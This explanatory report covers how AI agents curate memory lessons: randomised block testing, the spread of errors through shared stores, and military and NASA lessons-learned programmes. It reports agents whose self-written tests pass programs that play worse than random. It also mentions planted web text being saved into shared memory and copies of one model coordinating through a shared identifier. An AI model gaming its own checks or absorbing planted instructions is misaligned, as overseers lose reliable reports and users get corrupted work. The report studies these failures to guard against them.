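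When an agent retrieves memories by similarity, a test of their value can make an unused memory look useless. Behnam and Wang (2026) point out in *Causal Memory Policy* that deleting a memory the search never retrieves changes nothing, so a test that compares results with and without it in the store will value it at zero. In two tests of questions about long conversations, this happened to 54 and 67 percent of the memories needed to answer the questions.

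A memory's similarity to the task is also a poor guide to its usefulness. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks from the same point with and without one item of the agent's history, such as an earlier failed action. An item's similarity to the task had almost no correlation (−0.011) with its effect on the outcome, and the item made no measurable difference in 86.9 percent of 1,041 comparisons. The items were records from within a task, not lessons from earlier ones, but the result suggests that lessons would be hard to test one at a time.

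### Randomised block curation

Pham and colleagues get the missing comparison by leaving lessons out at random. Their method, randomised block curation, begins once the playbooks exist.

1. A program sorts each playbook's lessons into eight blocks by similarity of meaning, so that each block covers roughly one topic.
2. The agent works through practice tasks that it did not use to write the playbook. Before each run, the program includes or omits every block by the equivalent of a coin toss.
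3. The program estimates how much each block changes the success rate.
4. It keeps the blocks with a positive effect, best first, up to 40 percent of the playbook's original length.
5. It does the same for all three playbooks, then scores seven options on fresh practice runs. These are the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook. Later tasks use the winner.

If $y$ is the score on a run and $z_j$ is 1 when the run includes block $j$ and 0 when it does not, the effect of the block is

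$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 0]$$

The coin tosses make this a fair comparison. Hard tasks, easy tasks and the other blocks are equally likely to fall on either side. To reduce the effect of chance further, the program fits all the effects together and gives each task $x_i$ its own baseline $\alpha_{x_i}$:

$$\min_{\alpha,\theta}\ \sum_i \Big(y_i - \alpha_{x_i} - \sum_j \theta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

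The last term pulls all the estimates toward zero by about the same proportion, so it rarely changes their order.

Suppose the billing company's playbook has two blocks. One is about resetting the test database, and the other tells the agent to write to the customer after every change, which customers often don't want. The company runs the agent on 40 old tickets, tossing a coin for each block on each ticket to decide whether to include it, and each of the four combinations happens to get ten runs.

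| Blocks in the prompt | Successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Database only | 8 |
| Customer messages only | 3 |
| Both | 6 |

Runs with the database block succeeded 14 times out of 20 and runs without it 8 times out of 20, so its estimated effect is 30 percentage points. Runs with the customer-message block succeeded 9 times out of 20 and runs without it 13 times out of 20, for an estimated effect of −20 points. The company should keep the first block and drop the second. If it had only compared the whole playbook with none, it would have seen 6 successes against 5 and kept both.

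Forty runs would be too few in practice. The variance of each estimate is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40 runs, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) could be as large as 16 points. The researchers used 684 runs per playbook on AppWorld, which brings the standard error below 4 points. A one-point effect from a single lesson would still be too small to detect, so they test blocks of lessons. Every run tests all eight blocks at once, whereas removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision.

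### Where the gain came from

| What the agent had in its prompt | Average score, 19 combinations |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons that the system itself rated best | 53.8 |
| Lessons most similar to the task | 53.8 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.4 |
| Randomised block curation | 66.9 |

Most of the improvement came from writing three playbooks and testing them. Choosing the best whole playbook on practice tasks, with the option of using none, gave a score of 66.4. Measuring blocks added half a point on average. It added 1.1 points for ACE, but for Dynamic Cheatsheet it was slightly worse than choosing a whole playbook, perhaps because entries in a sheet that the model rewrites as a whole depend on one another.

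Block testing is more valuable when a company has only one playbook or a very long one. It raised the average score of a single playbook from 55.5 to 61.6. The researchers also let ACE's playbooks grow for up to ten passes through the training tasks. In the 27B model's per-test case, these playbooks averaged 46.6 when used whole. The best choice on practice tasks was to use no playbook, which scored 78.4. Block testing still found useful lessons and reached 84.9.

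On ACE, writing and testing with the full method took an average of 1,162 million tokens, compared with 227 million for writing one playbook. The agent then read about 74,000 fewer tokens per task than with a whole playbook. If every token cost the same, the company would need about 12,600 tasks to recover the difference, though better results might justify the expense sooner.

The method also needs practice tasks that resemble the real work and a reliable record of success on them. AppWorld's practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark than its final tasks, which largely explains why the chosen Dynamic Cheatsheet playbook for Gemma scored 7.1 points below no playbook. The study covers only open models of up to 31 billion parameters and playbooks that are finished before use. Larger commercial models may write fewer harmful rules, but nobody has repeated the experiment with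 them.

### Cheaper checks

Having the model judge its lessons again with better information may not help enough. When Pham and colleagues told Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator whether each practice run had succeeded, the 9B model scored only 26.6 in three tests with the lessons the curator kept, compared with 37.4 after block testing of the same playbooks. The outcomes didn't help enough because the curator still had to work out which lesson had caused them.

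Testing the whole memory on unseen tasks takes less computation than testing each block and gives most of the benefit. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) let an agent rewrite its strategy, skills and procedures repeatedly, and kept a new version only if it scored higher on a separate set of tasks. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld from 64.6 to 69.3 percent. It made no significant difference on three other benchmarks, and it never did significantly worse than no memory. Without the separate test, the agent got a perfect score on the tasks it had learned from and scored 33 points lower on new ones.

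To tell which of its lessons help, an agent needs a test it doesn't control. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs. Every program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own final tests, yet 15 of the 35 played worse than random moves. A hidden test that returned only "accept" or "reject" raised the average Breakout score from 7.7 to 15.4 with the same number of attempts. Showing the agents their scores on that test made the results worse for five of six models.

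Another option is to test each lesson before storing it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the agent state when a lesson applies, what it changes and what result to expect. They then try the lesson temporarily on three kinds of task: those it should improve, similar-looking ones where it might do harm, and old ones the agent already solves. If the lesson helps only in some cases, the system narrows its condition once and tries again. The similar-looking tasks could have exposed the problem with the `complete_task` rule, and the narrower version might have said to give an answer only when the task asks a question. Tang and colleagues report that 3.6 percent of the lessons they stored were harmful. Targeted tasks probably make the effect of a single lesson easier to see, but someone has to write them, and a program must be able to score them.

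Human review is harder to assess, because the available tests compare text written by people with text written by models. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that skills written by people raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points in three agent setups, while skills written by the agents lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *Skill∞* (2026) used the newer GPT-6 Luna on the same benchmark. The agent completed 45.5 percent of tasks without skills, 42.9 percent with its own, 56.4 percent with those written by people and 60.7 percent with those from an automatic optimiser. People wrote better skills than the agents did in both papers, but this doesn't show that a person reading an agent's playbook would catch its mistakes. For example, the rule about non-empty answers sounds sensible unless the reviewer knows that many tasks expect no answer.

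For most companies with old tasks that a program can score, the best first step is to write several playbooks and compare each one with using no playbook. Block testing makes sense afterward if the chosen playbook is long or if all of them do harm.

### Work without a clear score

Many office tasks have no equivalent of a failed test. On AppWorld, Pham and colleagues tried having a second model grade the work instead, but the lessons chosen using its grades did not work for two of the models. This was true with every set of grading instructions, and even with a judge from another model family.

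Comparing two pieces of work may be easier than grading one. In *ConMem* (2026), the model answers the same request with and without a memory, and a judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. The judge isn't told which answer used the memory, and their order is random. The billing company could have its support manager compare fifty pairs of draft customer replies this way. A human judge would avoid some of the biases that models share, though the manager might still choose a more polished reply over the correct one.

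Another approach is to check the transcript for signs that the lesson influenced the agent. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) separates whether the agent acted on a memory from what the action led to, and doesn't treat a failed task by itself as evidence that the memory did harm. This can show which lessons agents ignore, which is useful when a playbook is too long. It can't replace comparing runs with and without the lesson, because the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done without it.

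Companies with many users can run the comparison on real work. GitHub ran A/B tests of Copilot's repository memory, giving it to one group of users and not to another. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's changes when it had memory and 83 percent when it did not. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews was 77 percent with memory and 75 percent without it. The tests covered the whole memory, so they don't show which facts helped. Merge rates are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a developer can merge a change that later turns out to be wrong.

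Smaller companies would struggle to detect such differences. By the variance formula above, it takes about 400 proposed changes for a rise from 83 to 90 percent to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. A rise from 75 to 77 percent takes about 7,300 reviews. A billing team that handles fifty tickets a month would need eight months to detect the first difference and about twelve years to detect the second.

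A test that compares an agent with and without its memory can also go wrong unnoticed. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes a project whose earlier tests compared two agents that both ran without memory, because the system saved its notes where no program read them. After the developers fixed this, the agent in a repeated test retrieved its own answers from the previous attempt. One switch for turning memory off also changed which documents the agent could use. Each fault made memory look beneficial. Printing the number of lessons loaded in each run beside the score would have exposed the first fault.

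## How does a mistaken lesson spread across many agents?

A company that can't measure the effects of its agents' lessons may still share them, because sharing text takes almost no effort. A mistaken lesson in one agent's memory folder damages only that agent's work, but in a store that a thousand agents read, it can damage all of their work by the next morning. Deleting it from the store may not remove it from the other places it has reached.

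### Four routes between agents

A mistaken lesson spreads fastest through a shared memory store. *O teu agente sonha?*, a column in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, gives an invented example in which an agent mistakes a commercial exception for a rule and records it in shared memory. The next day, other agents apply it to every customer. Such a note reaches every agent if the harness loads it at the start of each session, but only agents working on related tasks if they have to search for it.

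People also copy skill files from project to project. Suppose another team copies the billing team's testing skill, including the line "Run them again until they pass." The copy has no link to the original, so it stays wrong after the billing team corrects its own file.

A company may also deliberately give one agent's lessons to a new agent so that it doesn't start with nothing. The new agent usually gets the lessons without the transcripts behind them, so it can't check how many runs support each one.

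The last route needs no shared notes. An agent that follows the bad advice about tests might write a script that retries every failing test five times. An agent on another team, with no access to the billing store, later reads the script and assumes it is company practice. Deleting the lesson leaves the script in place, along with the transcripts from which an agent can learn the same error again.

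Outsiders can use these routes too. If someone puts false text in a web page, document or message, an agent that reads it may save it as fact, and a shared store would then pass it on to the other agents.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose that each of 1,000 workers has a 5 percent chance of holding some false belief, and that each learns independently of the rest. On average 50 of them hold it, and the number rarely strays far from 50. If all 1,000 instead read one store that has a 5 percent chance of containing the error, either nobody holds the belief or everybody does. With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard deviations of the share who hold it are

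$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 0.007 \ \text{(separate)}, \qquad \sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 0.218 \ \text{(shared)}$$

| | Workers learn separately | Workers read one store |
|---|---|---|
| Average share who hold the false belief | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 points | 22 points |
| Chance that nobody holds it | Practically zero | 95% |
| Chance that at least 100 workers hold it | Less than one in a billion | 5% |

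If each worker with the false belief costs the company £1,000, the first company loses about £50,000 every time. The second usually loses nothing, but one time in twenty it loses £1 million. The average loss is the same, but a company might not survive losing £1 million at once. The first company also has about 950 workers who know better, so a customer may get different answers from two of them and complain. In the second company, the workers all agree on the point, so customers won't get conflicting answers about it.

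Errors that are only partly shared fall in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two workers' errors, the variance of the share is

$$\mathrm{Var} = p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.7 to 6.9 points. Copies of one model probably have some correlation even without a shared store, because they tend to draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. *The Same Dice*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland in November 2026, describes an experiment in which forty fresh copies of one Claude model each chose a number from 1 to 100. All forty chose 37. When the instructions asked for a number that few other copies would pick, 18 of the forty chose 60, which they had calculated from a session identifier that all of them could see. Copies that received a private token instead spread out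 about as well as dice would. Picking a number is much simpler than drawing a lesson from a failed task, so the experiment doesn't show how large $\rho$ is for lessons. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks of individual agents might compound into unwanted outcomes for the group.

If a shared store contains 100 lessons and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4 percent. All the agents at a company with a large shared store will therefore probably share a few mistaken lessons at any time.

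Sharing can also make each lesson more reliable. Suppose the store accepts a lesson only when at least two of three agents reach it separately. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of making the same mistake, the chance that the store accepts the mistaken lesson falls to $3(0.05)^2(0.95) + 0.05^3$, or about 0.7 percent. This figure holds only if the agents err independently. Three copies of one model that read the same misleading test log would probably agree on the wrong lesson.

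### The harm done before anyone notices

The number of tasks that agents complete under a bad lesson is the number of agents times the tasks each does in a day times the days until somebody removes the lesson. If 1,000 agents share the lesson, each does 20 tasks a day, and the lesson lasts five days, they complete 100,000 tasks under it. If it matters in perhaps 2 percent of them, 2,000 may have gone wrong. One agent with the same lesson in a private file would do 100 tasks in those five days, and the lesson would matter in two.

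But reviewers also catch a shared error sooner. Suppose the company checks one task in every hundred at random, and the reviewer recognises the error on sight. On average, the first catch comes after about 100 affected tasks, however many agents there are. The thousand agents produce 400 affected tasks a day, so the first catch takes about six hours. The single agent produces one every two or three days, so it takes about 250 days.

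The advantage disappears if the correction is slow. If the reviewer's report takes two days to reach someone who can edit the store, the thousand agents complete another 800 affected tasks, while the single agent completes about one. A company with a shared store therefore gains a lot from correcting a mistake soon after the first report.

### March's model of organisational learning

James March, who had described superstitious learning with Barbara Levitt, modelled how an organisation and its members learn from each other in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). In his simulation, reality consists of 30 points, each with one true answer out of two. Each of 50 members starts with a random position on every point, which may be right, wrong or no opinion. The organisation has a "code", meaning its shared rules and accepted beliefs, which starts with no opinion on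 anything. Each round has two steps:

1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has a position that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability $p_1$.
2. The code learns from the members who are right on more points than it is. If those who disagree with the code on a point outnumber those who agree by $k$, the code changes its position with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$. With $p_2$ at 0.5, a majority of one gives the code a 50 percent chance of changing, and a majority of three gives it 87.5 percent.

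No one in the model checks their beliefs directly against reality. The code improves only because some members are right where it is wrong. Once every member agrees with the code, learning stops and any remaining errors are permanent.

Fast learning from the code can therefore make its errors permanent. Suppose the code is wrong on a point that 20 of the 50 members have right. If members adopt the code's position with a probability of 0.9 each round, on average only two of the 20 still disagree after one round, and probably none after two. With a probability of 0.1, 18 still disagree after one round and about 11 after six, so the code has much longer to learn from them. March found that organisations whose members learned slowly from the code ended up with more knowledge. For a given average speed, a mix of fast and slow learners did better than members who all learned at the same rate. Where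 members learned fast, moderate staff turnover also helped, because new recruits brought beliefs that differed from the code, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced.

The comparison with agents works well when they share a store. The store corresponds to the code, and agents that load it at the start of every run learn from it almost at once, although they don't always follow what they read. After one morning, nearly every new transcript comes from an agent that had the lesson in its context window, which leaves little evidence of what happens without it.

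The comparison fails in three respects.

- A member of March's organisation who adopts the code's position loses the old one. An agent's weights don't change, so a company can recover the model's original behaviour by running it without the lesson. It can create as many slow learners as it wants.
- March's members start with random and independent beliefs. Copies of one model begin much more alike, so runs without the lesson restore less variety than new recruits would. Using several base models would probably restore more.
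- March's code learns only from members who know more than it does. A memory store has no such filter unless the company builds one, and models rate their own lessons so poorly that Pham and colleagues did as well by choosing lessons at random.

### Does sharing help?

The best argument for sharing lessons is that agents otherwise repeat each other's mistakes. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a Windows build problem that takes 40 minutes to fix and comes back two days later, when a new session writes the same faulty line. The slides recommend keeping such facts in a project file that every agent can read.

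Ma and colleagues provide direct evidence that agents can use each other's lessons. A new agent that inherited all four kinds of text in their design (domain facts, ordered cases, rules and skills) scored the maximum of 4.0 on each of the six kinds of task, as the original agent had. They then removed one kind of text at a time on two tasks chosen to test the transfer. Removing the domain facts lowered the average score to 3.0, the ordered cases to 3.2, the rules to 3.3 and the skills to 3.4. An agent with only general rules scored 2.9.

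Both agents reached the maximum on the six tasks, so the result can't show whether anything was lost in the handover. The test also doesn't show what happens when some of the inherited text is wrong, because all of it was useful. In one task, the agent avoided adjusting the system too early less often without the domain facts, only 20 percent of the time. An agent that depends this much on inherited text would probably also follow it when it is wrong.

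In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared private and shared memory directly. Teams of agents worked through sequences of 100 tasks, and a model graded their finished work and the communication within each team. The researchers tried three arrangements on coding tasks with Qwen3-32B. The overall score below is the average of the two grades over the sequence, with early tasks weighted more heavily.

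| What the agents kept | Work | Communication | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.24 | 44.23 | 48.01 |
| A private memory for each agent | 49.68 | 46.69 | 49.43 |
| One memory for the whole team | 46.79 | 45.96 | 48.62 |
| Private task histories, shared procedures | 46.52 | 40.32 | 46.92 |

The agents did slightly better work with private memories than with none, and worse work with a shared one. Wu and colleagues think this is because agents on a team have different roles, such as planning, writing and debugging code, and an agent can retrieve a procedure that suits another agent's role.

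The differences are small, however, and come from one model on one kind of task. How often the system turned experience into procedures mattered more. With private memories, the overall score was 49.43 when it did so every five tasks, but 45.07 when it did so every two, lower than with no memory. Wu and colleagues suggest that two tasks gave too little evidence for a reliable procedure. This agrees with March's warning about learning too fast, although waiting for ten or twenty tasks also lowered the score. The teams had at most seven agents, and the researchers didn't test how wrong lessons spread.

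### Forty-one facts out of fifty-seven

Agents can also damage a shared store by writing to it at the same time. One test in Anthropic's research on agent memory simulated the purchase of a company. Claude agents read a set of contracts and built a wiki about them, and Claude then wrote a legal brief from the wiki. According to 机器之心, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms at once and overwrote each other's entries. The table also left out some terms and had poor summaries of others. The brief covered 41 of the 57 facts Anthropic graded it on.

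Programmers call this kind of loss a lost update. Two agents open a table with ten rows. The first adds a row about one contract and saves the table. The second, still working from the ten-row version, adds a row about another contract and saves over the first agent's version. The table now has eleven rows instead of twelve, and neither agent sees an error.

Anthropic then had Claude review the failures, propose new instructions and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, each contract had its own page, and a single agent wrote each page, quoting the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the new wiki captured all 57 facts. Because the layout, authorship and wording changed together, the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from overwriting and how much from poor summaries. The new wiki was also tested on the same task whose failures had shaped its instructions.

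Anthropic's announcement of memory for Managed Agents describes several agents working in one store without overwriting each other. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the contract test, since the published descriptions of that test don't identify the storage it used. A common protection is to reject a save if the file has changed since the agent opened it, so the agent must read the new version and try again. This prevents lost updates, but an agent can still merge the two versions badly. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, documentation from the database company Neo4j, similarly warns that removing duplicates doesn't guarantee that every simultaneous write is merged correctly.

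### Safeguards

Experiments offer little guidance on how to control a shared memory store. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers pay more attention to gathering and retrieving memories than to governing or discarding them. Most of the advice comes from makers' documentation and ordinary software practice.

Separate stores limit how far an error can spread. If 1,000 agents work in 20 teams of 50 and each team has its own store, a mistaken lesson reaches 50 agents, and the standard deviation in the earlier example falls from 22 points to about 5. But each team may then have to discover the same useful fact for itself. Hyperspell (2026), which sells memory software, describes a common compromise in which each agent has private notes, agents on the same task share a second set, and explicit rules determine what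 moves into the memory that everyone reads.

Agents should be able to read the company-wide text but not change it, and should save new notes in a smaller store, a setup that Managed Agents supports. A mistaken lesson then stays in the smaller store unless someone moves it. Read-only access also blocks the simplest way for planted text to reach every agent, but an error that a person approves still spreads.

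Each shared file needs a named owner who decides what goes in. The Portuguese column raises the questions of who may write in each place, who approved a change and on what basis. The owner can review lessons before release, as military lessons-learned offices do, and must judge how much independent evidence supports each one. Neo4j's documentation advises keeping the source evidence and distinguishing repeated requests from separate observations. Otherwise, twelve agents that copied one lesson could be counted as twelve separate observations.

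With staged release, only a few agents get a new lesson at first. Suppose a company gives a lesson to 50 of its 1,000 agents for a day, and they do 1,000 tasks. The lesson affects about 20 of those tasks, compared with 400 if all the agents had it. If agents normally complete 80 percent of such tasks, the standard error of the comparison with the other agents is about 9 percentage points. A lesson that cuts success to 20 percent would be obvious after one day, while one that cuts it to 70 percent would take about four days to detect. Comparing success on all tasks would make the problem hard to see, because even complete failure on the affected 2 percent would lower the overall success rate by only 1.6 points. A company could also permanently withhold the newest lessons from a few agents, which would preserve some of the disagreement that March's organisations lost.

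Saved versions, like those that Managed Agents keeps, let developers undo a mistake. In an emergency, a developer can also archive a whole Managed Agents store, which stops new sessions from attaching it, but i-SCOOP notes that archiving is permanent. Restoring an old version corrects only the store. The team that copied the testing skill still has the bad line unless its copy records where it came from, and somebody has to find the script that retries failing tests.

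## What happened when the military and NASA kept lessons-learned systems?

The US armed forces and NASA built shared collections of lessons, written and read by people, decades before AI agents existed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined these systems repeatedly since the 1980s. In several reports, it found that people had run into problems their colleagues had already recorded, sometimes years earlier.

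### From an event to a changed practice

GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit of the space agency, uses a diagram based on work by the researchers Rosina Weber, David Aha and Irma Becerra-Fernandez to show how a lesson should be passed on.

1. Collect: people write down what happened, drawing on accident reports, project reviews and meetings.
2. Verify: experts check that the lesson is correct and decide whether it applies to one project, one department or the whole organisation.
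3. Store: the lesson goes into a database with categories and keywords.
4. Distribute: the organisation either "pushes" the lesson to people who might need it or leaves them to "pull" it out with a search.
5. Reuse: somebody applies the lesson to new work.

People who run these systems often distinguish a lesson observed from a lesson learned. A lesson is observed when somebody writes it down, and learned once the organisation has changed what it does and checked that the change worked. At the billing company, a note saying that the test database needs resetting is a lesson observed. It becomes a lesson learned if a developer makes the test command reset the database automatically and the false failures stop.

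NASA defines a lesson learned as knowledge gained by experience, and asks that each one be significant, factually correct and tied to a specific design, process or decision. An entry can meet these conditions even if nobody has changed anything. The armed forces' joint programme is stricter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list its five phases as discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination, so somebody should fix the problem and assess the fix before the lesson is shared.

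### The Army's reviews and its lessons centre

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s, according to Wharton Executive Education's *After-Action Reviews* (2021). After an exercise or operation, participants discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why the two differed and what to do next time. The aim is to learn rather than assign blame. At the Army's combat training centres, observers and electronic instruments record the exercise so soldiers can compare their memories with the record.

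The written after-action report, a separate document, summarises the exercise's objectives, limits and main participants, then describes each success or problem and recommends an action for it. These reports supply most of the material for the services' lessons databases.

The Army's lessons-learned programme started in 1986. The Center for Army Lessons Learned manages it for the Training and Doctrine Command, which runs the Army's schools and writes its manuals. By 1995, about 25 civilian and military analysts there were collecting observations from exercises and operations and looking for recurring weaknesses. According to an undated account on Social Media Today, the centre's collection teams brief a commanding general on their findings, and a network of 29 analysts works with units, schools and training centres to gather lessons in one place and share them in another.

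Even with this arrangement, lessons could go unused. GAO's *Army Training*, a 1993 audit, found that units kept repeating the same mistakes at the training centres. When fighting began in the Persian Gulf, Army officials hurried to fix training problems that could lead to friendly fire. The Army had identified most of those problems two years earlier. The Training and Doctrine Command had no procedure for ranking lessons by importance or tracking whether its schools used them.

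The Army later handled friendly fire much better. Its analysts studied the incidents at its main training centre from 1990 to 1993, and it drew up a plan to correct the causes. According to GAO's *Military Training* (1995), incidents at the centre then fell by more than half. A before-and-after comparison at one site can't rule out other causes, but this is the audits' clearest example of a lesson followed from observation to a measured result.

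### Where the other services stalled

The 1995 audit also covered the Navy, the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Joint Staff, which coordinates the services. They recorded after-action reports in a standard electronic format, the Joint Universal Lessons Learned System (JULLS). But each service ran its own programme, and the Defense Department had no common rules for these programmes.

| Step | What GAO found |
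|---|---|
| Collect | Marine Corps officials estimated that they received fewer than half of the after-action reports on major exercises |
| Analyse | Only the Army routinely looked for trends, so the others could not easily tell serious problems from minor ones |
| Distribute | One Air Force command held over 4,000 lessons and received about one request a week from its units in 1994 |
| Reuse | Several Marine representatives knew of nobody in their unit who had used the database |
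| Check the fix | The Navy did not require it, and regional commanders seldom tested solutions in planned exercises |

If every request to that Air Force command had returned ten different lessons, its units would have needed nearly eight years to look at each lesson once. Some units didn't know the database existed. Navy staff said they were too busy to use theirs and lacked the skills to search it quickly.

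Mistakes therefore recurred. After the American intervention in Somalia, an Air Force report observed that almost every problem there "has already been documented in JULLS". A 1991 Joint Staff report noted that people lacked training on the system for planning air and sea transport, and officials told GAO that the same gap had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s.

Service officials replied that they didn't need formal analysis of the databases because leaders learned about the most serious problems through conferences, meetings and planning discussions. The auditors answered that the problems kept recurring, which suggests that these informal channels weren't enough. The Defense Department generally accepted the findings and said competing demands for limited resources were to blame.

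The military created the Joint Lessons Learned Program in 2000 to improve sharing, but sharing was still patchy about two decades after the 1995 audit. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* found that regional commands and the Army used the newer joint database to varying degrees when recording lessons about contractors, because its functions were limited. In 2018 the auditors looked at the F-35, a fighter jet flown by three services. The Marines were writing after-action reports on it but passed lessons to the Air Force and Navy by phoning people they knew, according to Washington Technology's *What the F-35 can teach us about not sharing lessons learned* (2018).

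Erwin, in *Massive volumes of 'lessons learned' not put to use*, reports a GAO finding that defence planners did not consistently consult past lessons when they wrote or revised plans. One reason was that the Joint Staff's guidance didn't specifically require them to.

### NASA's database and the Mars Polar Lander

NASA started its Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992 and put it online two years later. By 2002 it held more than 900 lessons. NASA's rules required project managers to consult it before major milestones and to submit their own significant lessons.

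The 2002 audit followed the loss of two spacecraft at Mars in 1999. One of them, the Mars Polar Lander, had cost $113 million to develop. It was not designed to send data to Earth while it descended and landed, although NASA had learned why such data mattered when its Mars Observer mission, launched in 1992, failed. Without the data, a review board could identify only a probable cause, which was that the lander's software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut the engines down too early.

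GAO surveyed all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, and 115 replied.

- 27 percent had not known about the database before the survey.
- 43 percent had submitted no lesson in the previous two years, and 23 percent had submitted at least one.
- 58 percent said that NASA's processes and systems did not let them retrieve the right lessons at the right time.

Almost 90 percent of the managers said they knew a great deal about lessons from their own programme, but none said so about lessons from other NASA centres. They learned mainly from project reviews and conversations with colleagues. Searching the database returned too much irrelevant material, and one official said going through it had taken about two weeks. Some managers also feared that admitting a mistake would make them look like bad managers. The managers' first choice for how NASA could improve was mentoring.

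GAO described a more successful database at Ford. Each plant had to raise its productivity by 5 percent a year, so managers consulted the database for ideas that would help them meet that target. NASA's managers had no comparable reason to use theirs. Ford's experts checked the entries, and the system showed users new ones whenever they opened it.

### NASA ten years later

NASA responded to the 2002 audit by improving the database's search and accepting lessons in more formats. It also drafted a strategic plan for managing knowledge, which it never finished. In 2005 it adopted new rules that gave each entry a long series of checks:

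1. A person or project submits a lesson to a committee at their NASA centre.
2. The committee consults an expert if necessary and adds a recommendation.
3. A manager at the centre clears the text for export controls, patents, legal problems and public release.
4. A manager at headquarters reviews it.
5. A curator uploads it to the database.

The committee was also supposed to get the recommendation into the centre's own documents and training. This task matters most because it turns an entry into a change in practice.

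The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that eight of the ten centres had not fully followed the rules. Four had no committee, and six did not link lessons to their engineering standards.

The auditors also surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 missions that NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database, twelve had contributed to it, and only six described it as useful. One manager who found nothing helpful said that "we were able to say that we had checked this box."

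NASA's centres and headquarters submitted 265 lessons in the six years from 2005 to 2010. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of the agency's planetary spacecraft, was the only centre to contribute consistently, with 71. Kennedy Space Center submitted 78 lessons about the Space Shuttle in a single year. All other submissions came to 116, or about 19 a year.

Funding doesn't seem to explain why some NASA centres contributed more lessons than others. From 2008 to 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons. Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, though part of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency.

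Timing and incentives are better explanations. NASA's 2002 and 2005 rules called for lessons throughout a project, but its 2007 rules called for them only at the end. Since projects last for years and managers change, the person writing the lessons may never have seen the early mistakes. One manager pointed out that nobody pays for writing lessons and that NASA breaks up most of a mission's team soon after launch.

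NASA's engineers could learn from past projects without using the database. The manager of a series of satellites said that the team had applied each satellite's lessons directly to the next one and saw no reason to enter them in the database. This works as long as the same people build the next satellite, but it doesn't help another centre or a new team that takes over the series.

The Inspector General questioned whether NASA should keep spending about $750,000 a year on the system. NASA's Chief Engineer defended the cost by pointing to monthly usage figures, and said that NASA would appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer and produce a strategy by March 2013. The auditors accepted this plan, but the draft plan of 2002 gave them reason for caution, and they kept open their recommendation about the database's value until NASA had acted.

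### What the reviews achieve

The audits concern how lessons reach people who weren't there. Research on the reviews themselves is more encouraging. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), combined 46 samples from 31 studies, with 2,136 participants (counting a team as one participant in some studies). They measured the effect as

$$d = \frac{\bar x_{\text{review}} - \bar x_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

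where the numerator is the difference in average performance with and without a review, and $s$ is the spread of performance between participants. The average was 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.67 means that the average participant with a review did as well as somebody at the 75th percentile without one.

They describe this as a 25 percent improvement. That seems to mean a rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, rather than 25 percent more work, because their other percentages match the same conversion.

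A larger meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) covered 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of 0.79. It counted several kinds of training outcome, which may explain part of the difference. Reviews worked better when participants had an objective record of what they had done. The earlier analysis found almost no difference between reviews with and without recordings or similar aids (0.66 against 0.62), though only six samples lacked them.

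Many of the studies did not randomly assign people to reviews, and 40 of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis came from simulations. Studies that used objective measures found a smaller effect (0.58) than those that relied on ratings (1.07). In a summary for teachers of health professionals, the Australian Catholic University rates the quality of the 2013 analysis as only modest because its studies varied so much in design and results.

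Two details make it hard to apply these results to AI agents. First, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded solitary reflection, such as keeping a diary. A review had to include other team members or at least one outside source of information, like an observer or a recording. An agent that judges what went well from its own transcript is closer to a person with a diary, while one that also receives test results is closer to a proper review. Second, reviews led by an impartial facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, or 0.53 without the three large results. Those without a facilitator had an effect of 0.25, based on only two samples.

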